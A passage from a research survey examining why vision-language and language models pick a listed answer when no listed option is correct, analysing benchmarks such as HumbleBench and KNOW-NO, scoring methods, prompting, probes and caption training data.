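To find out how often models fail because they misread the image, Miyai and colleagues stated the answer in the prompt. A prompt might say that the answer is three, then offer "two", "four", "eight" and "None of the above". GPT-4o mostly answered correctly, which suggests that its main weakness is image understanding. LLaVA-NeXT-13B, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL still did very badly, so poor image understanding can't fully explain their failures.

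Prompting helped some models and hurt others. For LLaVA-NeXT-34B, dual accuracy on absent answers was 53.2% with the plain prompt, 55.2% with an instruction to answer "None of the above" if every option was wrong, and only 29.9% with "None of the above" as an extra option. That last prompt also included an instruction to answer directly with a letter, so the extra option may not be the cause of the drop. Asking models to think step by step raised LLaVA-OneVision from 4.5% to 37.9% but left InternVL2-8B's score unchanged. Asking GPT-4o to judge its own answer, and withdrawing the answer if it said "False", raised its score on deleted answers from 52.3% to 75.1%. But its accuracy with the answer listed fell from 80.2% to 69.8%, so part of the gain came from rejecting more answers whether or not the right one was listed.

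Instruction tuning worked better than prompting but had a drawback. Miyai and colleagues tuned two LLaVA-NeXT models on 10,000 questions, of which 60% were ordinary, 20% omitted the right answer from the options and 20% had the wrong image. The example answers to the faulty questions were "I cannot answer" or, if the options included one, a choice such as "None of the above".

| | LLaVA-NeXT-13B | LLaVA-NeXT-34B |
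|---|---|---|
| Absent answers, best prompt (dual accuracy) | 38.8% | 55.2% |
| Absent answers, after tuning (dual accuracy) | 47.6% | 63.8% |
| Ordinary accuracy before tuning | 76.7% | 84.3% |
| Ordinary accuracy after tuning | 68.9% | 78.6% |

For questions with the wrong image, the larger model did slightly worse after tuning (70.2%) than with the best prompt (72.5%).

What the models learned depended on which kind of faulty question they were trained on. After training on ordinary questions plus unrelated answer sets, the 34B model rejected 96.1% of unrelated sets but only 46.7% of lists with the right answer missing. When lists with the right answer missing replaced the unrelated sets in training, it rejected 96.4% of unrelated sets and 73.9% of lists with the right answer missing. If training only lowered a general reluctance to reject lists, the choice of faulty questions would not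 make such a large difference to the second figure. A model seems to need specific training to notice that the right answer is missing from a list of related options.

### The same behaviour without images

KNOW-NO also bears on the image-text explanation, but only through Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, because GPT-4o and Claude 3 take images. Gemma's results don't help, because it often failed to follow the format even when the right label was listed. In many of Llama 3's apparent failures, it gave an answer that wasn't on the list. Mistral provides the best evidence of the three. It got 87.53% of MC-TEST right with the answer listed and 33.60% with the answer deleted and no hint, and it was one of the two models that most often chose a wrong listed option.

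Kim and Jung provide a cleaner example in Qwen3-8B, also a text-only model. They explicitly told it to abstain if no option was valid, and counted only answers that were either ABSTAIN or a listed option. On general-knowledge questions that it had answered correctly every time before they removed the correct option, it picked an invalid option instead of abstaining 32.7% of the time.

Image-text pairs therefore can't be the only source. These results also aren't evidence for alignment training over other explanations, because all four text-only models had already received it.

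### Design errors and how they show

| Error | Sign in the results |
|---|---|
| Another listed label is also right | People "fail" too, and different models settle on the same remaining label |
| The items are too hard | Accuracy with the right label listed is close to guessing |
| The wrong labels were selected for fooling a similar model | The tested model falls behind rivals that it beats elsewhere |
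| The remaining labels have nothing to do with the item | Almost every model rejects almost every list |
| The prompt demands a listed label | Strong and weak models alike score near 0 after the deletion |
| The rejection option appears only after the deletion | A weak model scores higher without the right label than with it |
| The scorer reads only the letter | The recorded choice disagrees with the words beside it |
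| The dataset was in the training data | The model writes the deleted label in its original spelling |

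## When models do name categories that were not listed

Vision-language models can name unlisted categories even when the prompt forbids it, which is when any tendency to avoid those categories should be strongest. Kisel and colleagues gave four models all 1,000 class names from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and told them to answer only with names from the list. The models still gave unlisted answers for between 0.9% and 26.8% of the images. The test used 31,250 photographs from 625 of the classes. Annotators had relabelled these photographs by hand because many of the original labels are wrong.

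### Three tasks and a repair

The study compares three ways of using a model as a classifier:

- In the *closed-world* task, which puts the list in the prompt, any answer that doesn't match a listed name, ignoring capital letters, is wrong.
- In the *open-world* task, which has no list, the model names the main object as specifically as it can. A text encoder then turns the answer and every class name into vectors, and the class name nearest to the answer becomes the prediction.
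- In the *multiple-choice* task, the prompt gives four options, at least one of them right, and the model returns a letter.

The repair, called CW+, applies the open-world matching to unlisted answers in the closed-world task. If a model writes "keyboard" when the list has only "computer keyboard" and "typewriter keyboard", the program picks whichever is closer to "keyboard". The accuracies below use ImageNet's original labels.

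| Model | Unlisted answers | Accuracy before the repair | Accuracy after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 26.8% | 43.40% | 52.66% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 10.5% | 63.86% | 66.74% |
| GPT-4o | 5.3% | 75.40% | 76.40% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 0.9% | 64.14% | 64.31% |

All four models have been through image-text training and some form of alignment training, yet the highest rate of unlisted answers among them is thirty times the lowest. These stages therefore don't make every model keep to the listed categories.

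LLaVA-OneVision names unlisted categories most often here. But in the tests by Miyai and colleagues, its 7-billion-parameter version seemed the least likely to reject a list. The two versions differ in size, but Miyai and colleagues also offered a few lettered options, while the test here asked for a name.

### What the unlisted answers are

Many unlisted answers are naming errors. Kisel and colleagues sorted the unlisted answers by type, and 22% to 36%, depending on the model, were fragments of a listed name. Up to 3% were names from another widely used version of the ImageNet class list. Explicit abstentions made up 6.4% of GPT-4o's unlisted answers (about 105 of 31,250 images), and the other three models almost never abstained. The remaining 55% to 77% were labelled "wrong", which means only that they fitted none of the other types, so a correct name for something missing from the list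 would also count as "wrong".

The repair gives a second estimate. On images that have a right label on the list, it corrected 40% of LLaVA-OneVision's unlisted answers, 32% of Qwen3-VL's, 23% of GPT-4o's and 21% of InternVL3.5's. Where the repair worked, the model had probably recognised the object but used the wrong name, though the nearest name can also be right by luck. The published totals are higher because they count every unlisted answer on an image with no right label as a success.

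Other unlisted answers seem to occur because models follow the list less reliably when the prompt is long. LLaVA-OneVision gave unlisted answers for 168 of 625 images with one image per request, and for 258 with ten. Qwen3-VL's count rose from 28 to 61, while GPT-4o's was 23 both times. Sending more images at once doesn't change whether the right label is on the list, so a missing label can't explain the extra unlisted answers. The main experiment sent Qwen3-VL ten images at a time, so its 10.5% rate of unlisted answers would probably have been about half as high with single images.

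### Does a longer list produce more unlisted answers?

Kisel and colleagues state that unlisted answers become more frequent as the list grows, and that they don't occur in practice with four options. But their experiments compare only lists of 4 and 1,000 options, and the answer format also differs between them. The four-option prompt requires a single letter, so a model that follows it can't name an unlisted category.

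Another of their experiments suggests that this difference in format matters a great deal. They kept all 1,000 classes in the prompt but asked for a class number instead of a name:

| Model | Unlisted answers, names | Unlisted answers, numbers | Accuracy, names | Accuracy, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 168 of 625 | 0 | 42.56% | 7.68% |
| Qwen3-VL | 61 of 625 | 0 | 64.16% | 48.00% |
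| GPT-4o | 23 of 625 | 0 | 74.24% | 70.24% |
| InternVL3.5 | 6 of 625 | 6 | 63.68% | 57.60% |

Three of the models stopped naming unlisted categories, although the list was as long as before. They also became less accurate, so they weren't using the list better. A model that has to answer with a number or letter can seem to avoid unlisted categories when it is only following the format. The same problem affects *Revisiting MLLMs* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), which gave models 26 options lettered A to Z, always including the right one, and asked for a letter.

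Models sometimes name unlisted categories even when the list is short. In KNOW-NO, some models wrote the deleted answer even though only three options remained. *Data Quality Enhancement on the Basis of Diversity with Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar result for text classification. On three sentiment datasets with only two labels, more than 10% of an untuned model's outputs were irrelevant labels or broke the required format, compared with 0.5% on a dataset with five labels. The paper suggests this happens because two labels don't divide those texts well. A lukewarm review, for instance, is neither positive nor negative. If that is right, how well the list covers the inputs can matter more than its length.

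A direct test would ask the model for a category name every time and change only the length of the list. Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024) varied the length from 2 to 100 classes in *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, but they compared accuracy, which doesn't distinguish an unlisted answer from a wrong answer from the list.

### How scoring can hide unlisted answers

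Suppose a model sees 100 pictures of donuts, with "bagel" but not "donut" on the list. It answers "donut" for 40 of them and "bagel" for 60, so its true rate of invalid forced choices is 60%. The usual ways of scoring conceal this:

- If the scorer counts unlisted answers as wrong, the model gets 0%, exactly like a model that always answered "bagel".
- If the scorer discards them, 60 answers remain, all of them "bagel", and the rate appears to be 100%.
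- If the scorer maps them to the nearest listed class, "donut" probably becomes "bagel", and the rate again appears to be 100%.

All three methods are in use. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) counts outputs that match neither of two labels as errors. Its breakdown of errors reveals a difference between two versions of GPT-SW3-20B that the error rate alone would not show. One version chose the same listed label for nearly every item, while the instruction-tuned version made more errors by giving neither label. Kim and colleagues discarded unlisted answers, and the CW+ repair maps them.

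A fourth method takes the listed label to which the model gives the highest probability, instead of having the model write an answer. *Exploring Ordinality in Text Classification* (2024) uses this method. When Zhang and colleagues tried it with LLaVA-1.5-7B on ImageNet, accuracy rose to 35.3%, from 22.8% when the model answered freely without a list. But a generative model scored this way can't name a category outside the list, just as CLIP can't without a threshold.

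Mapping and probability scoring are reasonable ways to measure accuracy when the right label is nearly always listed. Testing for avoidance requires keeping the original answers and reporting the unlisted ones separately.

### Images with no right label on the list

Most of the photographs in the ImageNet test do have a right label on the list, so leaving the list is usually a mistake there. The exceptions are 1,345 images, or 4.3%, in which the annotators found nothing that belonged to any ImageNet class. Kisel and colleagues report how often each model gave an unlisted answer for these images and for the others:

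| Model | A right label is listed | One right label is listed, but the original label was wrong | No right label is listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 26.1% | 28.1% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3-VL | 9.9% | 13.8% | 24.2% |
| GPT-4o | 4.8% | 8.7% | 16.4% |
| InternVL3.5 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

(The first column combines their counts for images with one right label and with several.)

Every model named unlisted categories more often when no listed label was right. This may be partly because images whose original label was wrong are likely to be harder than average. The middle column offers a rough check, since it covers images whose original label was also wrong but that do have a right label on the list. Models named unlisted categories less often for these images than for those with no right label, so the lack of a right label probably makes some difference itself.

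But the difference is small. If every unlisted answer counts as a rejection of the list, d′ is between 0.45 and 0.69 for the four models, close to the imaginary Model B's 0.52. Naming slips lower these values because they count as rejections of adequate lists.

When no listed label was correct for an image, the models still chose one between 57% and 97% of the time. These invalid forced choices are weak evidence that models are reluctant to name unlisted categories, because the prompt allowed only listed names and offered no rejection option.

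Accuracy on the new labels doesn't reveal the problem either, because Kisel and colleagues count any answer on these 1,345 images as correct when there is no valid label to compare it with. A model that calls a donut a bagel is scored the same as one that answers "donut".

The annotators may also have been wrong in some cases when they judged that no label fits. When they rechecked the images where their single new label disagreed with the original, about half of their own labels were completely wrong. They didn't recheck the images with no label in this way.

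An unlisted answer can be better than the official one, even when an image supposedly has a right label. ImageNet originally labelled one photograph "breakwater", and annotators changed the label to "albatross" and "mountain". GPT-4o answered "seagull", which isn't an ImageNet class. Kisel and colleagues use the photograph to illustrate how a fixed label set forces a label onto an object outside it. If the bird is a gull, GPT-4o was right, and the annotators made the invalid forced choice. Strict scoring would still mark "seagull" wrong, and mapping the answer to an ImageNet class could easily turn it into "albatross". The caption doesn't say whether GPT-4o had the list in its prompt, so this may not be a case of a model leaving the list.

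### What models name when there is no list

When the prompt lists no categories, a model's answer shows what it would call the object by default. *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers* asked 13 models "What type of object is in this image?" on ten datasets. Their performance depends heavily on the scoring method. One measure requires the official class name to appear in the answer, so "sofa" fails if the label is "couch". Another uses a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, to judge whether the answer fits the label. On common objects and places, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 46.4% on the first measure and 78.7% on the second.

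The second measure can overstate accuracy because it counts very broad answers as correct. On datasets of car and aircraft models, LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored 76.7% with the language-model judge and 0.0% when the official name had to appear. In *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification*, Angheben, Berasi and colleagues (2026) found that almost 75% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers about cars and aircraft were correct but much too general.

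Angheben and colleagues then sampled 64 answers for each image and kept the best one. These answers were much more specific, and the researchers concluded that the model often knows the precise name but doesn't give it. They suggest that it prefers general words because those are more frequent in pretraining data. Keeping the best of 64 answers also counts lucky guesses, so the result is an upper limit on what the model knows.

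Because models tend to answer broadly, testing whether a list makes a model avoid a category also requires its answer for the same image without the list. Suppose a model calls a yellowhammer a "bird" without a list and a "goldfinch" when "goldfinch" is on the list. It didn't say "yellowhammer" in either case, so the list isn't why it left the name out. The wording of the no-list question also matters. *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers* reports that adding "Be specific" made the answers worse overall, while naming the domain, as in "What type of flower is in this image?", converted an average of 12.5% of the generic answers into specific ones.

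Depending on the model, 30% to 60% of the answers marked wrong closely matched something else that an automatic tagging program had found in the image. An unlisted answer may therefore correctly name an object other than the benchmark's target.

Removing the list can improve accuracy. Kisel and colleagues found that, after mapping in both conditions, LLaVA-OneVision scored 52.66% with ImageNet's 1,000 classes in the prompt and 62.00% without them. Qwen3-VL rose from 66.74% to 68.74%, while GPT-4o fell from 76.40% to 70.92% and InternVL3.5 from 64.31% to 59.23%. The prompts also differed in other ways, but the long list seems to have made it harder for LLaVA-OneVision to name objects it could recognise.

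## Telling reluctance from failure to recognise

A model may make an invalid forced choice because it is reluctant to reject the list or because it fails to recognise that nothing on it fits. To tell these apart, researchers can compare how often the model rejects lists that lack the right answer with how often it rejects lists that contain it. They can also count only the items that the model gets right when the right answer is listed. Some researchers also look inside the model for information that its answers don't show.

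### Measuring both kinds of error

Calculating d′ and c requires a test that offers the rejection option even when the right answer is listed, so that false rejections can occur. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2025) built such a test, HumbleBench, in *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models*. The October 2026 version has 22,831 questions about the objects in photographs, their attributes and the relations between them. Each question has four specific answers plus "None of the above", which is correct for 14.57% of them. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 41,843 candidate questions from annotated photographs, and four members of the team checked them all and removed 45%.

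The listed answers are often colours, counts or actions, but the decision is the same as in classification: choose something on the list or reject all of it. For the 20 open-source models, the rate of correct rejection (H) averages 25.74% and the rate of false rejection (F) averages 5.23%. These rates give z(H) = −0.65 and z(F) = −1.62. Therefore

d′ = −0.65 − (−1.62) = 0.97 and c = −½ [−0.65 + (−1.62)] = 1.14.

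A criterion of 0 would mean the models accepted bad lists as often as they rejected good ones. Their criterion was 1.14, which means they lean strongly towards choosing a listed answer.

Tong and colleagues then added a cautious prompt, which told the models to choose "None of the above" if they were uncertain or if the image didn't clearly support any option.

| Prompt | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
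| Standard | 25.74% | 5.23% | 0.97 | 1.14 |
| Cautious | 37.43% | 11.15% | 0.90 | 0.77 |

The cautious prompt made the models reject more lists of every kind. H rose, but F more than doubled and d′ fell slightly, so the rise in H doesn't show that the models got better at noticing when nothing fits. Their accuracy on questions with a right answer listed fell from 71.29% to 64.57%.

The paper itself gives different averages: d′ falls from 1.15 to 1.02, and c from 1.27 to 0.86. The difference comes from the order of the steps. Tong and colleagues calculated d′ and c for each model and then averaged them, while the table above averages the rates first. Because z is a curve and not a straight line, the results don't match. Two of the models show how large the effect can be:

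| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambrian | 65.32% | 28.64% | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| Molmo-D | 10.75% | 0.51% | 1.33 | 1.91 |
| Calculated from their average rates | 38.04% | 14.58% | 0.75 | 0.68 |

The combined d′ is lower than either model's because it averages a model that rejects readily with one that almost never does, so the per-model averages describe a typical model better. In both calculations, the cautious prompt mainly lowers the criterion, as it did for 18 of the 20 models.

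The small drop in sensitivity deserves less weight. More than half of it comes from Molmo-D and DeepSeek-VL2, whose accuracy on questions that listed a right answer fell by almost half under the cautious prompt, so the prompt seems to have disrupted their answers in general. Also, d′ is independent of the criterion only if the evidence follows normal distributions with the same spread for good and bad lists, and one pair of rates isn't enough to test that assumption.

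The calculation also assumes that choosing "None of the above" means rejecting the list. Ovis-2 tended to choose the last option, which was always "None of the above" in the standard test. When Tong and colleagues shuffled the options, its false rejections fell from 12.83% to 2.33%, and its d′ rose from 0.70 to about 1.12. But shuffling made little difference for most models.

### Current models

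Recent models do better, but none of the 27 models Tong and colleagues tested has both a high rate of correct rejection and a low rate of false rejection. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 51.78% | 4.65% | 1.72 | 0.82 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 47.38% | 5.97% | 1.49 | 0.81 |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking (9B) | 43.47% | 4.20% | 1.56 | 0.95 |
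| GPT-5 | 38.41% | 3.12% | 1.57 | 1.08 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 34.59% | 1.57% | 1.76 | 1.27 |

Qwen3-VL-235B is slightly better than the other four at separating good lists from bad ones, but it has the worst H because it requires much more evidence before it rejects a list. With Gemini-3-Flash's criterion, it would correctly reject about 52% of the bad lists, the same as Gemini-3-Flash.

Tong and colleagues conclude that Qwen3-VL-235B improved on the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B mainly in recognition, because it rejects bad lists hardly more often (34.59% against 32.33%). But it also makes about half as many false rejections (1.57% against 3.20%), so its d′ is higher (1.76 against 1.39). The larger model is therefore better at detecting missing answers, though its higher criterion keeps its rejection rate for bad lists close to the smaller model's.

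### When there is nothing to recognise

Tong and colleagues also replaced every photograph with the same image of random grey noise, so "None of the above" was the only defensible answer and no model could fail by confusing two similar objects. They ran this test on the 20 open-source models, which still chose a specific answer 46% of the time on average.

| Model | Rejections, real image and no right answer | Rejections, noise image |
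|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 32.33% | 90.52% |
| Gemma-3 | 20.05% | 78.88% |
| Llama-3.2 | 10.20% | 19.00% |
| VILA1.5 | 13.00% | 12.74% |

Qwen2.5-VL evidently does not generally avoid the rejection option, because it selects that option when the mismatch is extreme. Its failures on real photographs must depend on how plausible the listed answers look. VILA1.5 has nearly the same d′ on real photographs (1.40, against 1.39 for Qwen2.5-VL) but almost never rejects anything, even noise.

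That could reflect an extreme criterion, or VILA1.5 may be answering from the question text. Its answers to the noise image matched its answers for the missing photographs 41% of the time, about twice the rate expected from random guessing among five options. Even Qwen2.5-VL once answered "Grey" when asked about the colour of the sky in a noise image. If a model ignores the image in this way, its answers don't come from applying a strict criterion for rejection to visual evidence.

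Telling the models to rely strictly on visual evidence raised the average rejection rate on noise from 54% to 66%. But DeepSeek-VL2's rate dropped from 71% to 6%, so such an instruction doesn't help every model.

### Are people more sensitive or more willing to reject?

Five people each answered 50 ordinary HumbleBench questions, eight of which had no right answer listed. When no right answer was listed, they rejected all the options 67.5% of the time, while Gemini-3-Flash did so 52.5% of the time on the same questions. Tong and colleagues conclude that people reject unsupported options "considerably more reliably" than any of the models.

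The false rejections suggest the narrower conclusion that people were more willing than Gemini-3-Flash to reject a list, but no better at telling when they should. People wrongly rejected 7.62% of the good lists, and Gemini-3-Flash 3.33%. That gives people a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.88 and a criterion (c) of 0.49, compared with 1.90 and 0.89 for Gemini-3-Flash. People did have higher sensitivity than GPT-5 (1.50) and Grok-4.3 (1.08) on these questions.

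All of these values are rough, because the human rate of correct rejection is based on only 40 answers. Some of the official answers are also debatable. On 25 ordinary questions that all five people answered, the majority agreed with the official answer on 21 and disagreed on one. The other three had no majority answer.

In another set of questions, the researchers replaced the right answer with a new wrong one. People rejected 62% of these answer lists. When the researchers removed the right answer from the same questions without replacing it, the open-source models rejected an average of 24% of the lists, though GLM-4.1V-Thinking rejected 61%.

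### Questions that the model can already answer

Kim and Jung address failure to recognise more directly by separately analysing questions that a model reliably solved before they removed the right option. The results below come from 1,118 maths questions, and the prompt told the model to abstain if no listed option was correct.

| Model | Accuracy with the right option listed | Invalid forced choices, all questions | Invalid forced choices, reliably solved questions |
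|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.0-Flash | 96.2% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 11.6% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 20.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 52.2% | 45.5% |

The last two columns are close, so inability to solve the questions explains only a small part of the failures. But each model solved a different set of questions, so the final column is better for judging each model's behaviour than for ranking the models.

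In two of its written solutions, GPT-5-mini found the answer and saw that it wasn't listed, but chose another option anyway. For one question, it calculated the sum of an infinite series as 1.58198. It chose 1.581 when that was listed, and when it wasn't, it chose 1.618 as the closest remaining option. For the other, it worked out that the answer was 3, noted that 3 wasn't listed, and gave the answer to a related, better-known problem, explaining that, given the choices, "the intended answer must be 6".

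Some failures are less clear, because picking the best option is easier than judging that no option is good enough. A model may choose "donut" over "bagel" every time and still accept "bagel" as an adequate label when "donut" is removed. When Kim and Jung told the models not to explain their answers, the rate of invalid forced choices on reliably solved questions rose from 13.6% to 69.5% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and from 27.6% to 58.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, but barely changed for GPT-5-mini. The increases suggest that this difficulty matters, since a model that does not work out an answer first may have nothing definite to compare the options with.

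d′ and c also can't be calculated from this study, because ABSTAIN wasn't available when the right option was listed, so the rate of false rejection couldn't be measured.

### What the penalty should do

Kim and Jung's prompt stated a scoring rule: 4 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for ABSTAIN. Suppose a model gives its best option a probability p of being correct. The expected score from choosing it is

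4p − 1(1 − p) = 5p − 1,

which is above zero only if p is greater than 0.2. The model should choose an option above that threshold and abstain below it. With a penalty of L points, the threshold becomes L/(4 + L), so it is 0.11 for half a point and 0.33 for two points.

The larger penalties barely changed Gemini 3.0 Flash's behaviour, and the same was true of the other models. GPT-5-mini, for instance, made invalid forced choices on 13.1%, 12.8% and 13.2% of its reliably solved questions as the penalty rose, and no model's rate varied by as much as two percentage points. The wording of the instruction mattered much more for these models too:

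| Model | Scoring rule only | "If you are unsure, answer ABSTAIN" | Abstain if no option is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 23.5% | 21.5% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.1% | 48.2% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 75.7% | 65.0% | 45.5% |

The models may be ignoring the scoring rule, but a model that followed it perfectly would also give the same answers at all three penalties if p were always below 0.11 or above 0.33. If a model has calculated 1.58198 and treats the result as correct, it should put p near zero for every listed option. But if it assumes that one option must be the intended answer, p for the closest option could be well above 0.33, and choosing it would be reasonable. Telling the model that there may be no correct option removes that assumption, which could explain why this works better than a larger penalty.

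### What permission to reject can and can't fix

Permission to reject an image can help only if the model can tell when to reject it. Wang and Nalisnick (2025), in *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, found that telling models to reject ordinary photographs that didn't fit the categories, or were too unclear to classify, made several of them almost perfectly reliable. The same approach didn't work for galaxy images, because the models lacked the specialist knowledge to recognise ambiguous cases. This was a lack of sensitivity, so changing the models' criterion for rejecting an image could not fix it.

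Wang and Nalisnick also propose a way to predict, without labelled data, which situation applies. They have the model write several captions for the same image. In their examples, the model wrote varied captions for a blurred photograph but similar ones for a galaxy that human annotators disagreed about. Similar captions for images that experts find ambiguous suggest that the model doesn't recognise the ambiguity.

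The benefit of permission also depends on whether the original prompt mentioned rejection. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) altered questions about images so that the evidence no longer supported a single answer, for instance by masking part of the image. Under a standard prompt that didn't mention abstaining, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on only 1.2% of the unanswerable questions. Under a stronger prompt that warned of consequences for wrong answers, it abstained on 41.7%, while its accuracy on the answerable questions fell only from 60.7% to 59.7%. GPT-5's abstention rate rose from 4.9% to 37.2%, but its accuracy fell further, from 68.3% to 61.8%.

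Claude Sonnet 4.5 could evidently already distinguish many of these questions, so its original failure came partly from its decision threshold. HumbleBench's cautious prompt brought a smaller gain relative to its drawbacks, perhaps because "None of the above" was already an option in every question.

### Evidence from inside the model

If a model encodes that a question has no valid answer but answers it anyway, it hasn't failed to recognise the problem. Researchers test for this encoding with *probes*, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal states, or *activations*. Laubrock trained probes of this kind.

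In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) trained probes to distinguish questions that a given passage answered from those it didn't. The probes could do this even when the prompt didn't mention unanswerable questions. Mentioning them greatly improved the models' own answers. For Flan-T5 on one dataset, it raised the F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) for detecting unanswerable questions from 5.7 to 85.6.

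The same gap appears in models that write out long reasoning. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) told five such models to reply "I don't know" to unsolvable maths problems. On one dataset, the models did so for only 17% to 54% of the problems. Yet by the end of the reasoning, probes could tell solvable from unsolvable problems with over 80% accuracy for most of the models. That figure covers all the problems, so it doesn't show how often the probe was right when the model failed to abstain. Liu and colleagues also interrupted the reasoning and asked the models why the problem was unanswerable. The models often explained this correctly, but the question had already told them that no answer existed.

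A probe may also find information that plays no part in the model's answer. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) tested this in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*. They subtracted the average activations for answerable questions from those for unanswerable ones to get a direction in the space of possible activations. When they added enough of this direction while the model was running, the model abstained in 96% of cases. When they removed it, the model tended to answer even without enough information. However, they selected the direction for its effect on the word "unanswerable", so it may partly encode a tendency to produce that word.

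They also found that the direction separated answerable from unanswerable questions on several datasets, but the best threshold differed between datasets. A model that used this signal with one fixed threshold would have good sensitivity but still abstain too rarely on some datasets.

More recent results support the basic finding, with caveats. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, trained probes on six current open-weight models. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, each model's average AUROC was between 0.94 and 0.98. Yet the four smaller models responded correctly to only 32% to 43% of the questions, counting abstention as correct only when a question was unanswerable. A one-line instruction to abstain raised this to between 58% and 66%, which was better than using the probe to decide when the model should abstain.

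Some of the probes may have been responding to wording. On questions that nobody can answer, such as whether people invented or discovered mathematics, a classifier that saw only the words did almost as well as the probes. It failed on two datasets that pair each answerable question with a nearly identical unanswerable one, so the probes must have used something else there. But probes trained on maths questions didn't reliably work on questions about passages, or vice versa. So a signal for missing information in a question may differ from a signal for a missing label.

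*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) comes closer to the classification problem. It uses probes to score each option in a multiple-choice question and predict which one the model will choose. The right option is always listed. An extension could train probes to recognise correct options, then test them on questions with the right option removed. If every remaining option scored low and the model still chose one, that would be good evidence of reluctance. If "bagel" scored as high as "donut" normally does, the model would have failed to recognise that nothing fits.

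### How much is criterion and how much is sensitivity?

One way to divide the failures on HumbleBench is to hold each model's sensitivity, d′, fixed and set its criterion to 0. The rate of correct rejection, H, then satisfies z(H) = d′/2, and the rate of false rejection is 1 − H.

| Model | Correct rejections, actual | Correct rejections, c = 0 | False rejections, actual | False rejections, c = 0 |
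|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 52% | 81% | 5% | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 38% | 78% | 3% | 22% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 35% | 81% | 2% | 19% |

By this estimate, the criterion accounts for 60% to 70% of these models' failures to reject bad lists, and limited sensitivity accounts for the rest. The estimate assumes that the distributions are normal with equal spread and that 0 is the neutral point.

A criterion of 0 wouldn't be the best choice for HumbleBench, though, because about 85% of its lists contain the right answer. For Gemini-3-Flash, it would increase the share of lists wrongly accepted or rejected from 11% to 19%. If q is the share of lists without a right answer and both errors are equally bad, the criterion that minimises errors is

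c = ln[(1 − q)/q] / d′.

With q at 14.57%, the best criterion is 1.03 for Gemini-3-Flash, 1.13 for GPT-5 and 1.01 for Qwen3-VL-235B. Their actual criteria are 0.82, 1.08 and 1.27, so only Qwen3-VL-235B is clearly more reluctant than this mix of questions justifies. The models were given one question at a time, so they had no information about the mix, but a general prior that lists contain the right answer would lead to a similar criterion. If half the lists lacked a right answer, the best criterion would be 0, and all three models would be much too reluctant.

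The balance between reluctance and failure to recognise also changes with the task. Low sensitivity can't explain GPT-5-mini's two maths solutions, because the model had already written down the right answer. It explains most of the problem with galaxy images, and probably with the human-rights cases in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* too. The models failed those cases mainly on near misses, so they were willing to use the rejection option when the mismatch was obvious.

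## Does training on matched image-text pairs cause it?

Kim and colleagues suggest that training on "positive image-text pairs" may be to blame, but they don't spell out how. The full argument would go something like this:

1. Captions describe what a picture contains and rarely mention what it lacks.
2. A model that learns from captions therefore seldom sees a text that it should reject.
3. It comes to treat any text that accompanies an image as true of that image.
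4. A label set accompanies the image too, so the model picks a label even when none fits.

Captions don't mention what is missing from an image. The training objective determines whether a model still sees texts it should reject, and the evidence about label sets is mostly indirect.

### What captions leave out

People captioning a photo of a dog and a cat have little reason to write "there are no parrots". Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, attribute such omissions to ordinary habits of conversation, such as saying no more than the listener needs. They searched several training sets for negation words, checked samples by hand, and estimated what share of texts describe something as visibly absent. The estimate was 0.1% for LAION-2B, a huge collection of web images and captions. By comparison, the word "black" alone occurs in 3.2% of LAION captions.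 The estimates for the training data of two generative models, LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo, were 1.4% and 3.2%.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Know "No" Better*, found negation words in 0.70% of captions in LAION-400M, a smaller version. Many of those negated captions, such as advice on changing a car battery "WITHOUT losing settings", have nothing to do with the picture.

Instructions can change this habit. Kamath and colleagues had people caption 100 photographs under the instructions for COCO, a standard captioning dataset, and 2 captions contained a real negation. When the instructions asked for negation, 52 did.

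But a caption can mention something absent and still match its picture. "A donut, but no bagel" is true of the donut picture, so a model could train on millions of such captions without seeing any text it should reject. The hypothesis requires mismatched text to be rare, not the word "no".

### What each training objective can teach

CLIP does see mismatched text. In a batch of N images and their N captions, let s(i, j) be the similarity between image i and caption j. The half of the loss that matches images to captions is

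L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [exp(s(i,i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i,j)/τ)].

The other half of CLIP's training loss matches captions to images in the same way. When CLIP classifies an image, it computes the same fraction with labels in place of captions. During training, the other captions in the batch count as wrong answers, so CLIP learns from mismatched pairs as well as "positive pairs".

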